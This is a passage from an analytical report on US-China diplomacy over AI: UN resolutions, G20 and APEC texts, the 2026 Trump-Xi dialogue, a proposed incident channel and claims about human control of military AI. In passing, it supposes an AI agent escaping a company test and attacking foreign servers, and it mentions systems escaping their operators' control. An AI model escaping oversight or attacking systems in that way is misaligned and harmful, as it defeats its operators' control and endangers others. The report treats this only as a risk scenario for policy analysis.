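The first row matters most, and RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* makes the same distinction between the decision itself and the wider system around it. China accepted human control over the decision in Lima, declined human control over the actions that inform and carry it out in Seoul, and very probably abstained in 2025 when the text covered the whole command system. One would expect this pattern from a government that is content to have a person give the order but wants to keep its options open on everything else. Three cases are too few to prove this, particularly as the UN text also contained a demand and a commitment to disarmament.

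China had endorsed the Hague text, so its objection in Seoul was not to REAIM as such. The nuclear clause was probably not its only objection either, because it also declined the A Coruña text, which had no such clause. Loyalty to Russia cannot explain the difference between Seoul and Lima, because Sullivan's point that Beijing did not want to expose a gap with Moscow applies at least as strongly to Lima, where China stood alone with the United States.

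It is very unlikely, perhaps one chance in ten, that China declined the Blueprint because it rejected human control over the decision to launch. A government that held that view would have had trouble reversing it in nine weeks, though China may have changed its policy, since it had reportedly refused the American position as recently as May. The most likely reason is a combination of the nuclear clause's broader wording and the clauses around it, but the record cannot show how much each contributed. China's approval of a short sentence it had negotiated itself also does not show that it would have signed the same sentence in someone else's declaration.

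## Civilian AI texts at the United Nations, APEC and the G20

The United States and China backed each other's texts on civilian AI much more readily than those on weapons. In 2024 each led a UN General Assembly resolution on civilian AI and co-sponsored the other's. This cooperation at the UN ended after Trump returned to office. His administration voted against the members of a UN panel of AI scientists and rejects global governance of AI in principle. It still endorses AI texts at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies that includes both countries.

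### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The United States and 54 other states, including Brazil, Japan and Kenya, sponsored the 11 March 2024 draft of what became UN General Assembly Resolution 78/265. China was not among them but added its name later. The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March. More than 120 other states co-sponsored or backed the text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

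Members resolved to narrow digital divides and to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that would help to meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 2030 targets on poverty, health and other issues. Most of the practical requests are for governments to promote measures such as testing systems before deployment, letting outsiders report flaws and incidents afterwards, labelling AI-generated content, and sharing information about the risks of advanced systems. Members also called on one another to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

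China co-sponsored this list two months before it declined the ministers' statement in Seoul, so it evidently did not object to the principle of testing AI before deployment. Under the resolution, each government would promote testing within its own regulatory system, which modestly supports the view that China's objection in Seoul concerned who does the testing.

The Chinese-led text, Resolution 78/311, deals with access to AI. Members encouraged richer countries to offer poorer ones training, joint laboratories, technical help and technology transfer. They asked the Secretary-General to report "within existing resources" (without extra money) on the difficulties developing countries face. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation* (2024) reports over 140 co-sponsors.

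Washington co-sponsored the Chinese resolution at the UN General Assembly, according to both governments, although two passages in it look like complaints about American export controls on chips. Members called for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI, and they noted with concern that actions inconsistent with international law could hinder its development. The Biden administration could accept both passages because neither names a country or a measure. The resolution also limits technology transfer to "mutually agreed terms", which leaves an unwilling seller free to refuse, and near the top it reaffirms the American resolution.

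Many developing countries did not feel they had to choose between the two. Zambia helped table the American draft and later joined China in hosting a high-level UN meeting on AI capacity-building. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* presents the meeting alongside Resolution 78/311.

### Why both texts leave out military AI and catastrophe

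Both resolutions apply only to the "non-military domain". The American text includes this limit in its definition of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The Chinese text is more explicit, and members recorded that it "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes".

The sponsors did not explain in either text why they excluded military AI. One likely reason is that the Assembly took up both drafts under an agenda item on economic and social development, while weapons belong to the First Committee. Another is the definition of trustworthy AI, which requires systems to be explainable, preserve privacy and fully respect human rights. Few defence ministries would accept that standard for targeting software. Otherwise, any state with a large military would have had a reason to call for a vote, so the sponsors probably needed the exclusion to reach consensus.

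Neither the American text, Resolution 78/265, nor Resolution 78/311 mentions catastrophic harm. Resolution 78/265 comes closest with "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors", which ends a list of risks that includes digital divides, discrimination, damage to information integrity and loss of privacy. Resolution 78/311 refers only to "potential risks and challenges". Resolution 78/265 also encourages human oversight, but this means letting people affected by an automated decision have it reviewed. It does not address systems that escape their operators' control.

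The American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, used much stronger language when she introduced the resolution. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes her as saying that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". The example she gave next was deepfakes in political debates, although "existential" can suggest human extinction. The United Nations' summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, records no reference by her to weapons of mass destruction or loss of control.

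Both governments had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley less than five months before the first of these votes, so its absence from the UN texts is due more to the forum than to a change of mind. Most of the UN's 193 members have no frontier AI developers and wanted help with access to the technology, and the sponsors wrote the texts with those members in mind.

### The American turn against UN bodies

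In September 2024, the Biden administration joined the consensus on the Global Digital Compact, which UN members attached to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The compact committed members to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, both of which the Trump administration gradually came to oppose.

| UN text | How it passed | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265 on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Without a vote | Led the drafting | Co-sponsored |
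| Resolution 78/311 on capacity-building, July 2024 | Without a vote | Co-sponsored, according to both governments | Led the drafting |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Without a vote | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus |
| Resolution 79/325 creating the panel and the dialogue, August 2025 | Without a vote | Did not force a vote | Joined the consensus |
| Appointment of the panel's members, February 2026 | 117 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions | Against | In favour |

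Resolution 79/325 set up a panel of 40 scientists who serve in a personal capacity. They review existing research once a year and may not prescribe policy. The resolution also scheduled the first two meetings of the dialogue, for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Like the two resolutions of 2024, it covers only non-military AI. The United States could have called for a vote in August 2025 but did not. The administration may have been mildly indifferent or still working out its position.

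A month later, Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour along with China. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and argued that governing AI was not the organisation's job.

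That is a heavy charge against a body that is only allowed to summarise research, and the panel's powers do not seem to explain the vote. The administration seems more worried that governments could cite the panel's reports to justify rules that bind American companies, much as they cite the UN's climate panel to justify limits on emissions. Only a month earlier, Trump had ordered the United States out of the climate panel and dozens of other international organisations. The vote fits this general withdrawal from multilateral bodies, and it would probably have gone the same way if the scientists had been studying something else.

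The vote is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous Washington considers AI. It is still a setback for anyone who hopes the United States and China will agree on those dangers, because the panel is the only official body that almost every government has mandated to assess the evidence.

### The G20 principles of 2019

The United States and China first endorsed the same AI text in 2019, before any of the AI summits. In May, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that does not include China, adopted a set of AI principles with American support. In June, G20 ministers meeting in Japan drew their own non-binding principles from the OECD's, and the G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed them at Osaka.

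The G20 AI Principles cover inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, safety and accountability. On safety, they say AI systems should work properly and pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse. The text was written with products such as driverless cars and lending software in mind and does not mention catastrophe. It also asks those who build and run AI to respect "democratic values". China accepted that phrase in 2019, so its use in the Seoul leaders' declaration need not have been an obstacle if the hosts had invited China.

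In New Delhi in 2023, G20 leaders reaffirmed the G20 AI Principles and called for a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also considers risks. The US and Chinese governments both endorsed the declaration. Their agreement was limited, but it lasted through an American election, a trade war and the first round of chip controls.

### The APEC initiative from Gyeongju, 2025

APEC leaders issued the Artificial Intelligence Initiative (2026–2030) on 1 November 2025 at their meeting in Gyeongju, South Korea (APEC, 2025). It opens with AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide" through innovation, productivity and resilience. Manila Bulletin's *APEC leaders launch AI for All vision, adopt Gyeongju Declaration* (2025) lists its subjects as capacity building, innovation ecosystems and governance. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung, who chaired the meeting, presented the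 initiative as a way to spread AI's benefits to every citizen.

Trump announced trade deals in South Korea and left before the APEC summit began, according to Reuters, so he did not adopt the text in person. American officials stayed, and because APEC works by consensus, the United States could have blocked the text but did not. This is the same weak form of support as letting a UN resolution pass, although each of the 21 economies that negotiate an APEC text has far more influence over its wording than a single General Assembly member has over a resolution.

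In July 2026 China hosted an APEC forum on AI in Chengdu, which produced another statement. Participants encouraged economies to share experience of responsible development "while bearing in mind the diverse needs" of the members (APEC, 2026). By then APEC texts consistently presented AI as an opportunity and left each economy to handle it in its own way.

### The Shenzhen text and Trump's speech

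China chaired APEC in 2026 and hosted the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. On 14 November, EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported that Beijing wanted practical results on trade, connectivity, the digital economy and AI.

One of the planned results was a separate statement on AI. The Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad's *أبيك" يشدد على الاستخدام الآمن والموثوق للذكاء الاصطناعي لدعم النمو الشامل* (2026) reports that China proposed it to senior officials at the start of the summit week. The proposal concerned the role of the digital economy and AI in human well-being and would have combined wider use of AI with action against the risks of unsafe development.

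The leaders adopted a statement with a different name. The English text, published by APEC (2026), is about harnessing "digital and emerging technologies" for employment and prosperity. Its opening paragraphs discuss job creation, skills training and small businesses, and mention AI only in the name of the Gyeongju initiative. They leave out the warning about unsafe development, the part of the Chinese proposal closest to addressing catastrophic harm.

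The summit's main text, the Shenzhen Outlook, treats AI in much the same way. The leaders praised APEC's efforts to advance discussion of digital and emerging technologies, including the Gyeongju initiative, and supported a market-oriented, innovation-driven approach. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color had expected AI regulation to be one of China's two main causes as chair, and its article *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) noted that the text contained only this praise.

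The delegation from Taiwan, which has its own seat at APEC, told reporters on the eve of adoption that the main disputes were over concepts, names and terms, including "AI" and "SI". According to 聯合新聞網's *APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), the delegation also warned against seeing the disagreement as simply the United States against China, and added that APEC texts are often negotiated until the last minute. "SI" is the Trump administration's term, so American negotiators had presumably asked for it, and "digital and emerging technologies" would be an obvious compromise if negotiators could not agree on either abbreviation. No participant has confirmed that account.

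The Chinese and English versions of the Outlook differ on whether the clause about misuse of technology names AI. In the Chinese text, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the leaders encourage economies to address data breaches, online fraud and the deliberate misuse of "AI and other emerging technologies" for malicious activities. The English text, as quoted in TASS's *APEC to combat online fraud and AI-enabled crime*, refers to "deliberate misuse of digital and emerging technologies for malicious purposes". APEC negotiates in English, so the English wording is the better guide to what Washington accepted. The Chinese wording may be a loose translation, or Beijing may have wanted its own public to see AI mentioned. In both versions, the clause appears alongside data breaches and online scams, which suggests that it refers to ordinary crime, and it would be a stretch to read it as covering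 engineered pathogens.

The official title of the leaders' text from the APEC meeting in Shenzhen has "Outlook" in place of the usual "Declaration". But Chinese state media, including Global Times' *Xi charts new blueprint for Asia-Pacific development at APEC meeting in Shenzhen* (2026), reported that the meeting had adopted a leaders' declaration by consensus. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the host decided on the change, according to 聯合新聞網. The name makes no legal difference, since the leaders described their cooperation as voluntary and non-binding.

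Trump attended this time, and in his speech to the leaders on 19 November he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he called the technology "SI" and said it had harmful elements as well as benefits and required careful management. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that he warned regulation could hamper innovation. Xi had told business leaders in the same city the day before that the region should "deepen cooperation in the digital economy and artificial intelligence", according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). The two presidents also discussed AI at a separate meeting in Shenzhen.

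Trump's speech is consistent with his endorsement of the Outlook, which creates no regulator, shared rules or standing body on AI, and so contains nothing he objected to. His remark about harmful elements deserves more weight than the headlines gave it. He would hardly have raised the dangers in a speech against regulation if he thought they were invented, and his objection was to who would manage them. However, he did not name any dangers, and "careful management" could mean almost anything.

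The APEC outcome in Shenzhen is weak evidence of what China would accept on AI risk. Beijing reportedly wanted a statement that addressed unsafe development, but as host it needed a text that all 21 economies could endorse. Because APEC works by consensus, the text shows only what the most reluctant member would agree to, and on AI that member was probably the United States.

### What Washington has asked of the G20

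The United States declined to join the G20's declaration in Johannesburg in November 2025, for reasons that had almost nothing to do with AI. It boycotted the summit, mainly because of a dispute with South Africa's government, and had objected in advance to any leaders' declaration. The other members adopted one anyway, with China's support, and it includes an initiative to expand AI capacity in Africa.

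Washington took over the G20 presidency in December 2025, which lets it set the agenda and write the first drafts. It asked members to limit the G20's work to three themes: growth through lighter regulation, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies, particularly AI. The request presents AI as a source of growth and regulation as a burden, and no theme covers safety. The leaders meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. Any AI text they adopt will probably cover investment, energy and adoption, and is very unlikely to mention catastrophic harm. China has endorsed enough texts of that kind that it is unlikely to refuse over the AI language.

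### Initiatives that only one of them backs

The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is the most substantial Chinese text that was never a shared project. It is more direct about danger than any of the UN, APEC or G20 texts above. Beijing called on governments to keep AI under human control at all times, to stop terrorists and criminal groups from misusing it, and to test and assess systems according to their level of risk. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, technological monopolies, and unilateral coercive measures that disrupt supply chains, complaints that were plainly about American export controls.

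The United States has never backed the initiative, which included an attack on Biden's chip policy that no Biden official could have endorsed. The passages on danger are very unlikely to explain American silence, because the administration accepted similar statements about risk at Bletchley two weeks later. The initiative was a statement of Chinese policy with no host's list of signatories to join, so it is a stretch to say that Washington declined it.

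The proposed World AI Cooperation Organization is a clearer case, because China invited other governments to take part. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in Shanghai in July 2025, with the city as the likely headquarters, and Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in Gyeongju that autumn, as DW's *APEC summit adopts declarations on AI and demographic change* (2025) reports. The United States has stayed out. The plan combines the two things the Trump administration most dislikes in this field, a standing global body and Chinese leadership. Even an American government friendlier to the UN would probably have refused.

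For similar reasons, China is outside some American projects, including the network of AI safety institutes. The Trump administration added another in December 2025 with Pax Silica, a declaration by the United States and a group of partners on securing the minerals, chips and energy that AI depends on. Its purpose is to reduce reliance on China, which was not invited.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes. Four months later, at the APEC summit he chaired, the leaders' passage on innovation mentioned neither those rules nor his proposed organisation.

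## The Trump–Xi statements on AI in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the G20 summit: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Washington meeting produced the firmest results on AI, with both governments recording the same two commitments in writing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the broadest claim after the Shenzhen meeting, when he told a television interviewer that both presidents wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese government's account of that meeting does not include this claim.

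### Beijing in May

The best-documented result of the Beijing meeting is the slogan "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Daily Sabah's *Trump hails Xi summit as China quietly gains the upper hand* traces it to May, and Xi was still using it in Shenzhen six months later. It describes relations in general and commits neither side to anything on AI.

Later reports date the AI commitments to September. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) places the agreement on an alert system at the White House meeting, and ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) credits the same meeting with launching the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, or whether either government put anything about them in writing. The later reports could easily have left out an earlier remark. Sullivan's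 comment that Trump's team showed little interest in AI talks until the spring of 2026 would fit a conversation in Beijing, but he was not describing that meeting. Officials were still setting up the dialogue and the channel in September, so any agreement on guardrails in May had not put either in place.

### The September talks

On 7 September an AFP reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm that an AI dialogue would take place within weeks. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

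Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng held trade talks that included AI in the United States on the weekend before Xi's visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". In diplomatic usage, "candid" usually means there was some disagreement. According to 聯合新聞網, Bessent and He co-chaired this first round, discussed AI's risks and public benefits, and agreed to set up an incident channel and meet again by the end of the year.

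The presidents therefore approved plans that their negotiators had already made. That would explain why the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, reportedly said the summit itself brought "no specific new AI developments". The quotation comes from *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), an article on a minor news site, so it may not be reliable.

Both governments put their economic negotiators in charge of the AI talks, whereas security and foreign ministry officials had led the Geneva talks in 2024. Scott Bessent and He Lifeng are much more senior than the officials who met in Geneva, which gives the new talks more weight. They also negotiate over tariffs, rare earths and investment, so either could withhold agreement on AI safety to win trade concessions.

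### What the two governments wrote down

The White House posted a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), shortly before midnight in Washington on Friday 25 September, when it was already Saturday in Beijing. The Chinese foreign ministry published its account on Saturday, so the two texts may have come out within hours of each other.

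The American and Chinese statements agree on the main points. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes the American text, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". Mint, an Indian business newspaper, reports that the Chinese side listed an eight-point consensus that included a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, another round in November and a channel for AI-related incidents. Because each government published both commitments in its own name, the evidence for them is about as good as the evidence for the Lima sentence on nuclear launch decisions.

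The commitments are modest. "Exchange views" is one of the weakest phrases in diplomatic language, and "risks and benefits" covers everything from engineered pathogens to better crop forecasts. Neither government names a specific danger in its published wording.

Neither government has said what would count as an AI incident, and Stan notes that the fact sheet doesn't define one. Berkowitz (2026) could not tell which incidents would be serious enough to require an alert, or what the two sides would have to tell each other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Descriptions of the threshold have varied. According to Stan, the Americans proposed at the trade talks that alerts cover AI incidents that count as national security threats. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by November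 Bessent was speaking of serious incidents involving either side's models.

The definition matters because the plausible cases differ in how likely a government is to report them. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and started attacking Chinese servers, Washington would have a strong reason to call, since Beijing might otherwise take the attack for an American operation. If hackers working for one government used AI to attack the other country, their government would be very unlikely to report it. If a company found that its newest model could help someone make a biological weapon, the other government would learn of this only if the company's own government disclosed it, which might mean revealing how capable the model was.

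The published wording creates a channel but no duty to notify. Such a duty would need a definition of what must be reported, whereas a telephone line can work without one because either side can call whenever it is worried. Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone".

### Beijing's reply on "super intelligence"

According to the fact sheet, both leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China has not confirmed this. Trump had made a weaker claim on social media after the talks, writing that Xi "seemed to like" the name.

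According to Mint, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", and that all parties could discuss the matter further as the technology develops. Respecting the wording does not mean adopting it, and the ministry used "artificial intelligence" in its reply. Mint concluded that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's version.

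Beijing seems never to have adopted the term. In the Chinese account of the later Shenzhen meeting, Xi spoke of "artificial intelligence", and APEC negotiators in the same city reportedly argued over whether to write "AI" or "SI". Trump was still telling reporters on 20 November that Xi liked his term.

The dispute is only about a name and has little bearing on AI risk, but it shows how the two sides handle a difference they don't want to fight over. Washington announced an agreement, and Beijing never said it had agreed but did not contradict the announcement in public. The same could have happened with the American claims after Shenzhen.

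### The limits Washington set

Trump told reporters on the Saturday after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* also quotes him saying he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI. He estimated the American lead at one to two years and thought a country in the lead had no reason to open up its work. Mills reports that he wanted to leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail.

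Trump's two limits are compatible with the September commitments, because a government can warn a rival about an accident without slowing its own research or sharing a model. But the limits rule out any agreement to develop AI more slowly, and they would make it hard for American officials to show their Chinese counterparts what the strongest models can do.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more worried about where the dialogue might lead. According to Stan, he wrote on X that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He had taken the same position in New Delhi seven months earlier, and now applied it to talks his own government had just agreed to hold.

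China presented the dialogue as part of the global governance project that Kratsios rejects. On 28 September another foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that Beijing was ready to keep talking to Washington through the AI dialogue. Xinhua's Japanese service reports that he made the offer while calling for a fair system of global AI governance centred on the UN. The two governments want the same meetings for different reasons. This need not stop them from discussing a particular danger, but it would become a problem if either side tried to turn the talks into published rules.

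### Bessent's agenda and the new chip rule

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. According to Reuters, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control.

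If the two countries exchanged methods privately, no one would test anyone else's models, so Beijing would have to accept less than under the outside evaluation in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China did not endorse. But Bessent was describing American expectations, and the published accounts from September do not mention testing.

Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that tightened controls on AI chips. Washington had for years restricted which chips Chinese companies could buy, but they could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. The new rule restricts that remote access to advanced chips and servers. It also increases scrutiny of processor exports to several other countries, according to *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg report in Mint. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected,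 as Global Times (2026) reported, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

Bloomberg adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, although the Commerce Department issued it. Bessent, who is in charge of the AI dialogue on the American side, therefore runs one of the two bodies behind the newest restrictions on Chinese AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, includes his argument that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. He sees no contradiction between the chip rule and the dialogue because he thinks both reduce the danger. Beijing has always seen the controls as an attempt to hold China back, and at Geneva in 2024 its officials reportedly steered a conversation about AI risk towards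 the controls.

China did not let the rule disrupt the Shenzhen meeting. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, and Daily Sabah notes that the Chinese account does not mention semiconductor restrictions. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, quotes an economist at the bank Natixis who thinks Beijing is counting on Trump to restrain the officials who want further controls. If she is right, Xi had a reason to sound agreeable on AI in Shenzhen whatever he thinks of its dangers.

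### What each side said about Shenzhen

Three separate statements about AI came out of the Shenzhen meeting, and news reports have tended to merge them.

| Statement | Who made it | Where | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI should always remain under human control | Xi, 19 November | Chinese readout | AI in general |
| Humans should always be involved in military decisions | Bessent, 20 November | CNBC interview | Military AI |
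| The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" | Trump, 20 November | White House press briefing | "Super intelligence", with no details |

**The Chinese readout.** Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI, in which Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination "to guard against safety risks" and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention weapons, the dialogue or the incident channel.

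Xi's sentence on AI is a proposal. The readout attributes it to Xi alone and records no reply from Trump, whereas it identifies the points on which the two presidents agreed, such as a plan to develop the "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Straits Times therefore overstated the sentence when it reported that both sides "pledged greater cooperation" on AI.

Xi paired human control with safety risks, so he was probably thinking of AI in general, including systems that escape their operators. If so, his remark was more relevant to catastrophic harm than anything in the APEC texts the leaders endorsed that week. But China had already called for AI to stay under human control at all times in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, and Mills reports that Xi used the phrase in Washington in September. Officials often include standing policy in a readout even when the two sides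 did not discuss it for long.

Bessent described the military understanding in three ways in the same interview, as reported by Reuters. He said that the presidents had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

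These commitments differ in what they would allow. Many navies have air defences that can fire automatically, because people can't react quickly enough to an incoming missile. A rule about "any military decisions" would seem to forbid that, while a rule about major operations would allow it, and would also allow an AI system to pick thousands of targets once a general had ordered the campaign. All three versions go well beyond Lima, where Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

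VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported the following week that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work, which operations would count as major, or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent's phrase "when it says that both sides agree" sounds as if he had a text in mind, but nobody has released one.

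The claim is plausible. Bessent sat beside Trump at the start of the talks, so he would probably know what the presidents told each other. A listener could have taken Xi's published sentence on human control to include weapons. China also has little to lose by agreeing verbally that people should be involved in large military operations, since every army already fights that way.

There are also good reasons to doubt Bessent's account. The reports by Reuters, Bloomberg and VOA contain no Chinese confirmation. China has been reluctant to back texts on autonomous weapons at the UN, and it declined the REAIM Blueprint, which called for human control over the use of force. Bessent was presenting the trip as a success, and his department does not handle military policy. Xi probably said something in Shenzhen that Bessent could honestly summarise as he did (perhaps a 75% chance). It is much less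 likely (perhaps 25%) that Beijing would publish the version about "any military decisions" as its own position.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He is concerned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone defines which decisions must remain human. On that view, an agreement that a human must be "involved" offers little protection, because an officer could meet that requirement by approving every recommendation in two seconds.

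Trump said at the White House on 20 November that super intelligence "may be too super" and that he and Xi were therefore "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, calls this a significant change for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two governments would negotiate them. Bloomberg cites a Fox News report from the day of the summit in which Trump said that both leaders wanted regulations.

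The promise looks inconsistent with his speech to APEC leaders on 19 November, in which he rejected global regulation of the technology. It is less inconsistent if he objects to rules written by other governments and international bodies, since a bargain between two presidents would leave him in control of the terms. He may also have been improvising. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that he told the same briefing "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who believes that has a strong reason to avoid any guardrail that slows his own side.

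Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist quoted in the same article, thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage risks jointly while the US keeps its technological advantage. That reading fits the chip rule, Bessent's speech and Trump's remarks quite well. Still, Trump's comment that the technology may be "too super" is his clearest sign in these three meetings that he worries about how powerful AI is becoming, though he did not name a particular danger.

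The White House had not published an account of the Shenzhen meeting when Bloomberg reported on the talks, and it seems not to have released a fact sheet by early December. After the September summit, it posted one within hours. The American record on AI in Shenzhen therefore consists of spoken remarks by Trump and Bessent. If the presidents had agreed on specific wording, the White House would have had good reason to publicize it, so they probably did not.

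### The dialogue and the channel after Shenzhen

The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. 聯合新聞網 reported that both sides had confirmed the date and that their teams were settling the agenda and participants partly online and partly in person. Whether the officials met that day is unconfirmed. They may well have met without publicity, since the Chinese side has been reticent about these talks from the start. When a reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would hold its first meeting, Mao Ning advised him to ask the responsible department, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. The round may also have been postponed to the Miami summit.

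The incident channel does not appear to be working yet. On 10 November Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. There seems to have been no later announcement that it has opened. Two months is a short time to set up a secure link between rivals, but the governments would also have to agree on its purpose, and they have published nothing about that.

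The two armed forces also hold their own talks, which could in principle take up military AI. In September Beijing announced that they would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, but progress has been slow because American officials disagree among themselves. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, a South China Morning Post article carried by the Korea Times, reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November. It adds that, while the presidents were in Shenzhen, a maritime group met in Shanghai to discuss unsafe encounters, such as ships or aircraft coming too close to one another. The article does not mention AI in connection with either group. If the presidents did agree on human involvement in military decisions, these officials are among those who would have to turn that agreement into procedures.

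### The three-power declaration

Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia also met in Shenzhen on 19 November and issued a joint text that day. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) reproduces it in full. Its four points cover UN reform, supplies of refined petroleum products, limits on the International Criminal Court, and nuclear weapons. It does not mention human control, or AI under any name.

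In the fourth point, Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the Cold War formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also said that their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) traces the sentence on nuclear war to Ronald Reagan's 1984 State of the Union address and a joint statement with the Soviet Union the following year. It also reports that all three governments published similar versions of the declaration, differing mainly in the order of the countries' names. The declaration is therefore much better documented than anything Trump and Xi said about AI in Shenzhen, and the White House was evidently able to publish a text that day when it had one.

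The omission is notable because a declaration on nuclear risk was an obvious place to repeat the Lima sentence on launch decisions. Russia, which Sullivan says had opposed similar language, is the most likely obstacle. But Trump may also not have wanted to repeat an achievement of Biden's, and nobody has said whether any of the three proposed the sentence.

The planned nuclear dialogue could still take up AI. China has reasons to move slowly in that dialogue, because Washington wants to include China in a successor to New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons until it expired in February. Global Times argues that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal is so much smaller than the other two. Talks about AI in launch decisions would avoid that dispute.

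## What the two states did after endorsing

A government's conduct at home helps to show how seriously it took a text it endorsed. Of the civilian texts, the Bletchley Declaration is the best to check, because both states endorsed it three years ago and it contained an agenda. Its endorsers planned a shared scientific assessment of frontier risks, national policies that would include safety testing and more openness from companies, and, in the UK government's published copy, an "internationally inclusive network" of safety research. They set no deadlines, so a government cannot be in breach of the agenda.

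### The shared scientific assessment

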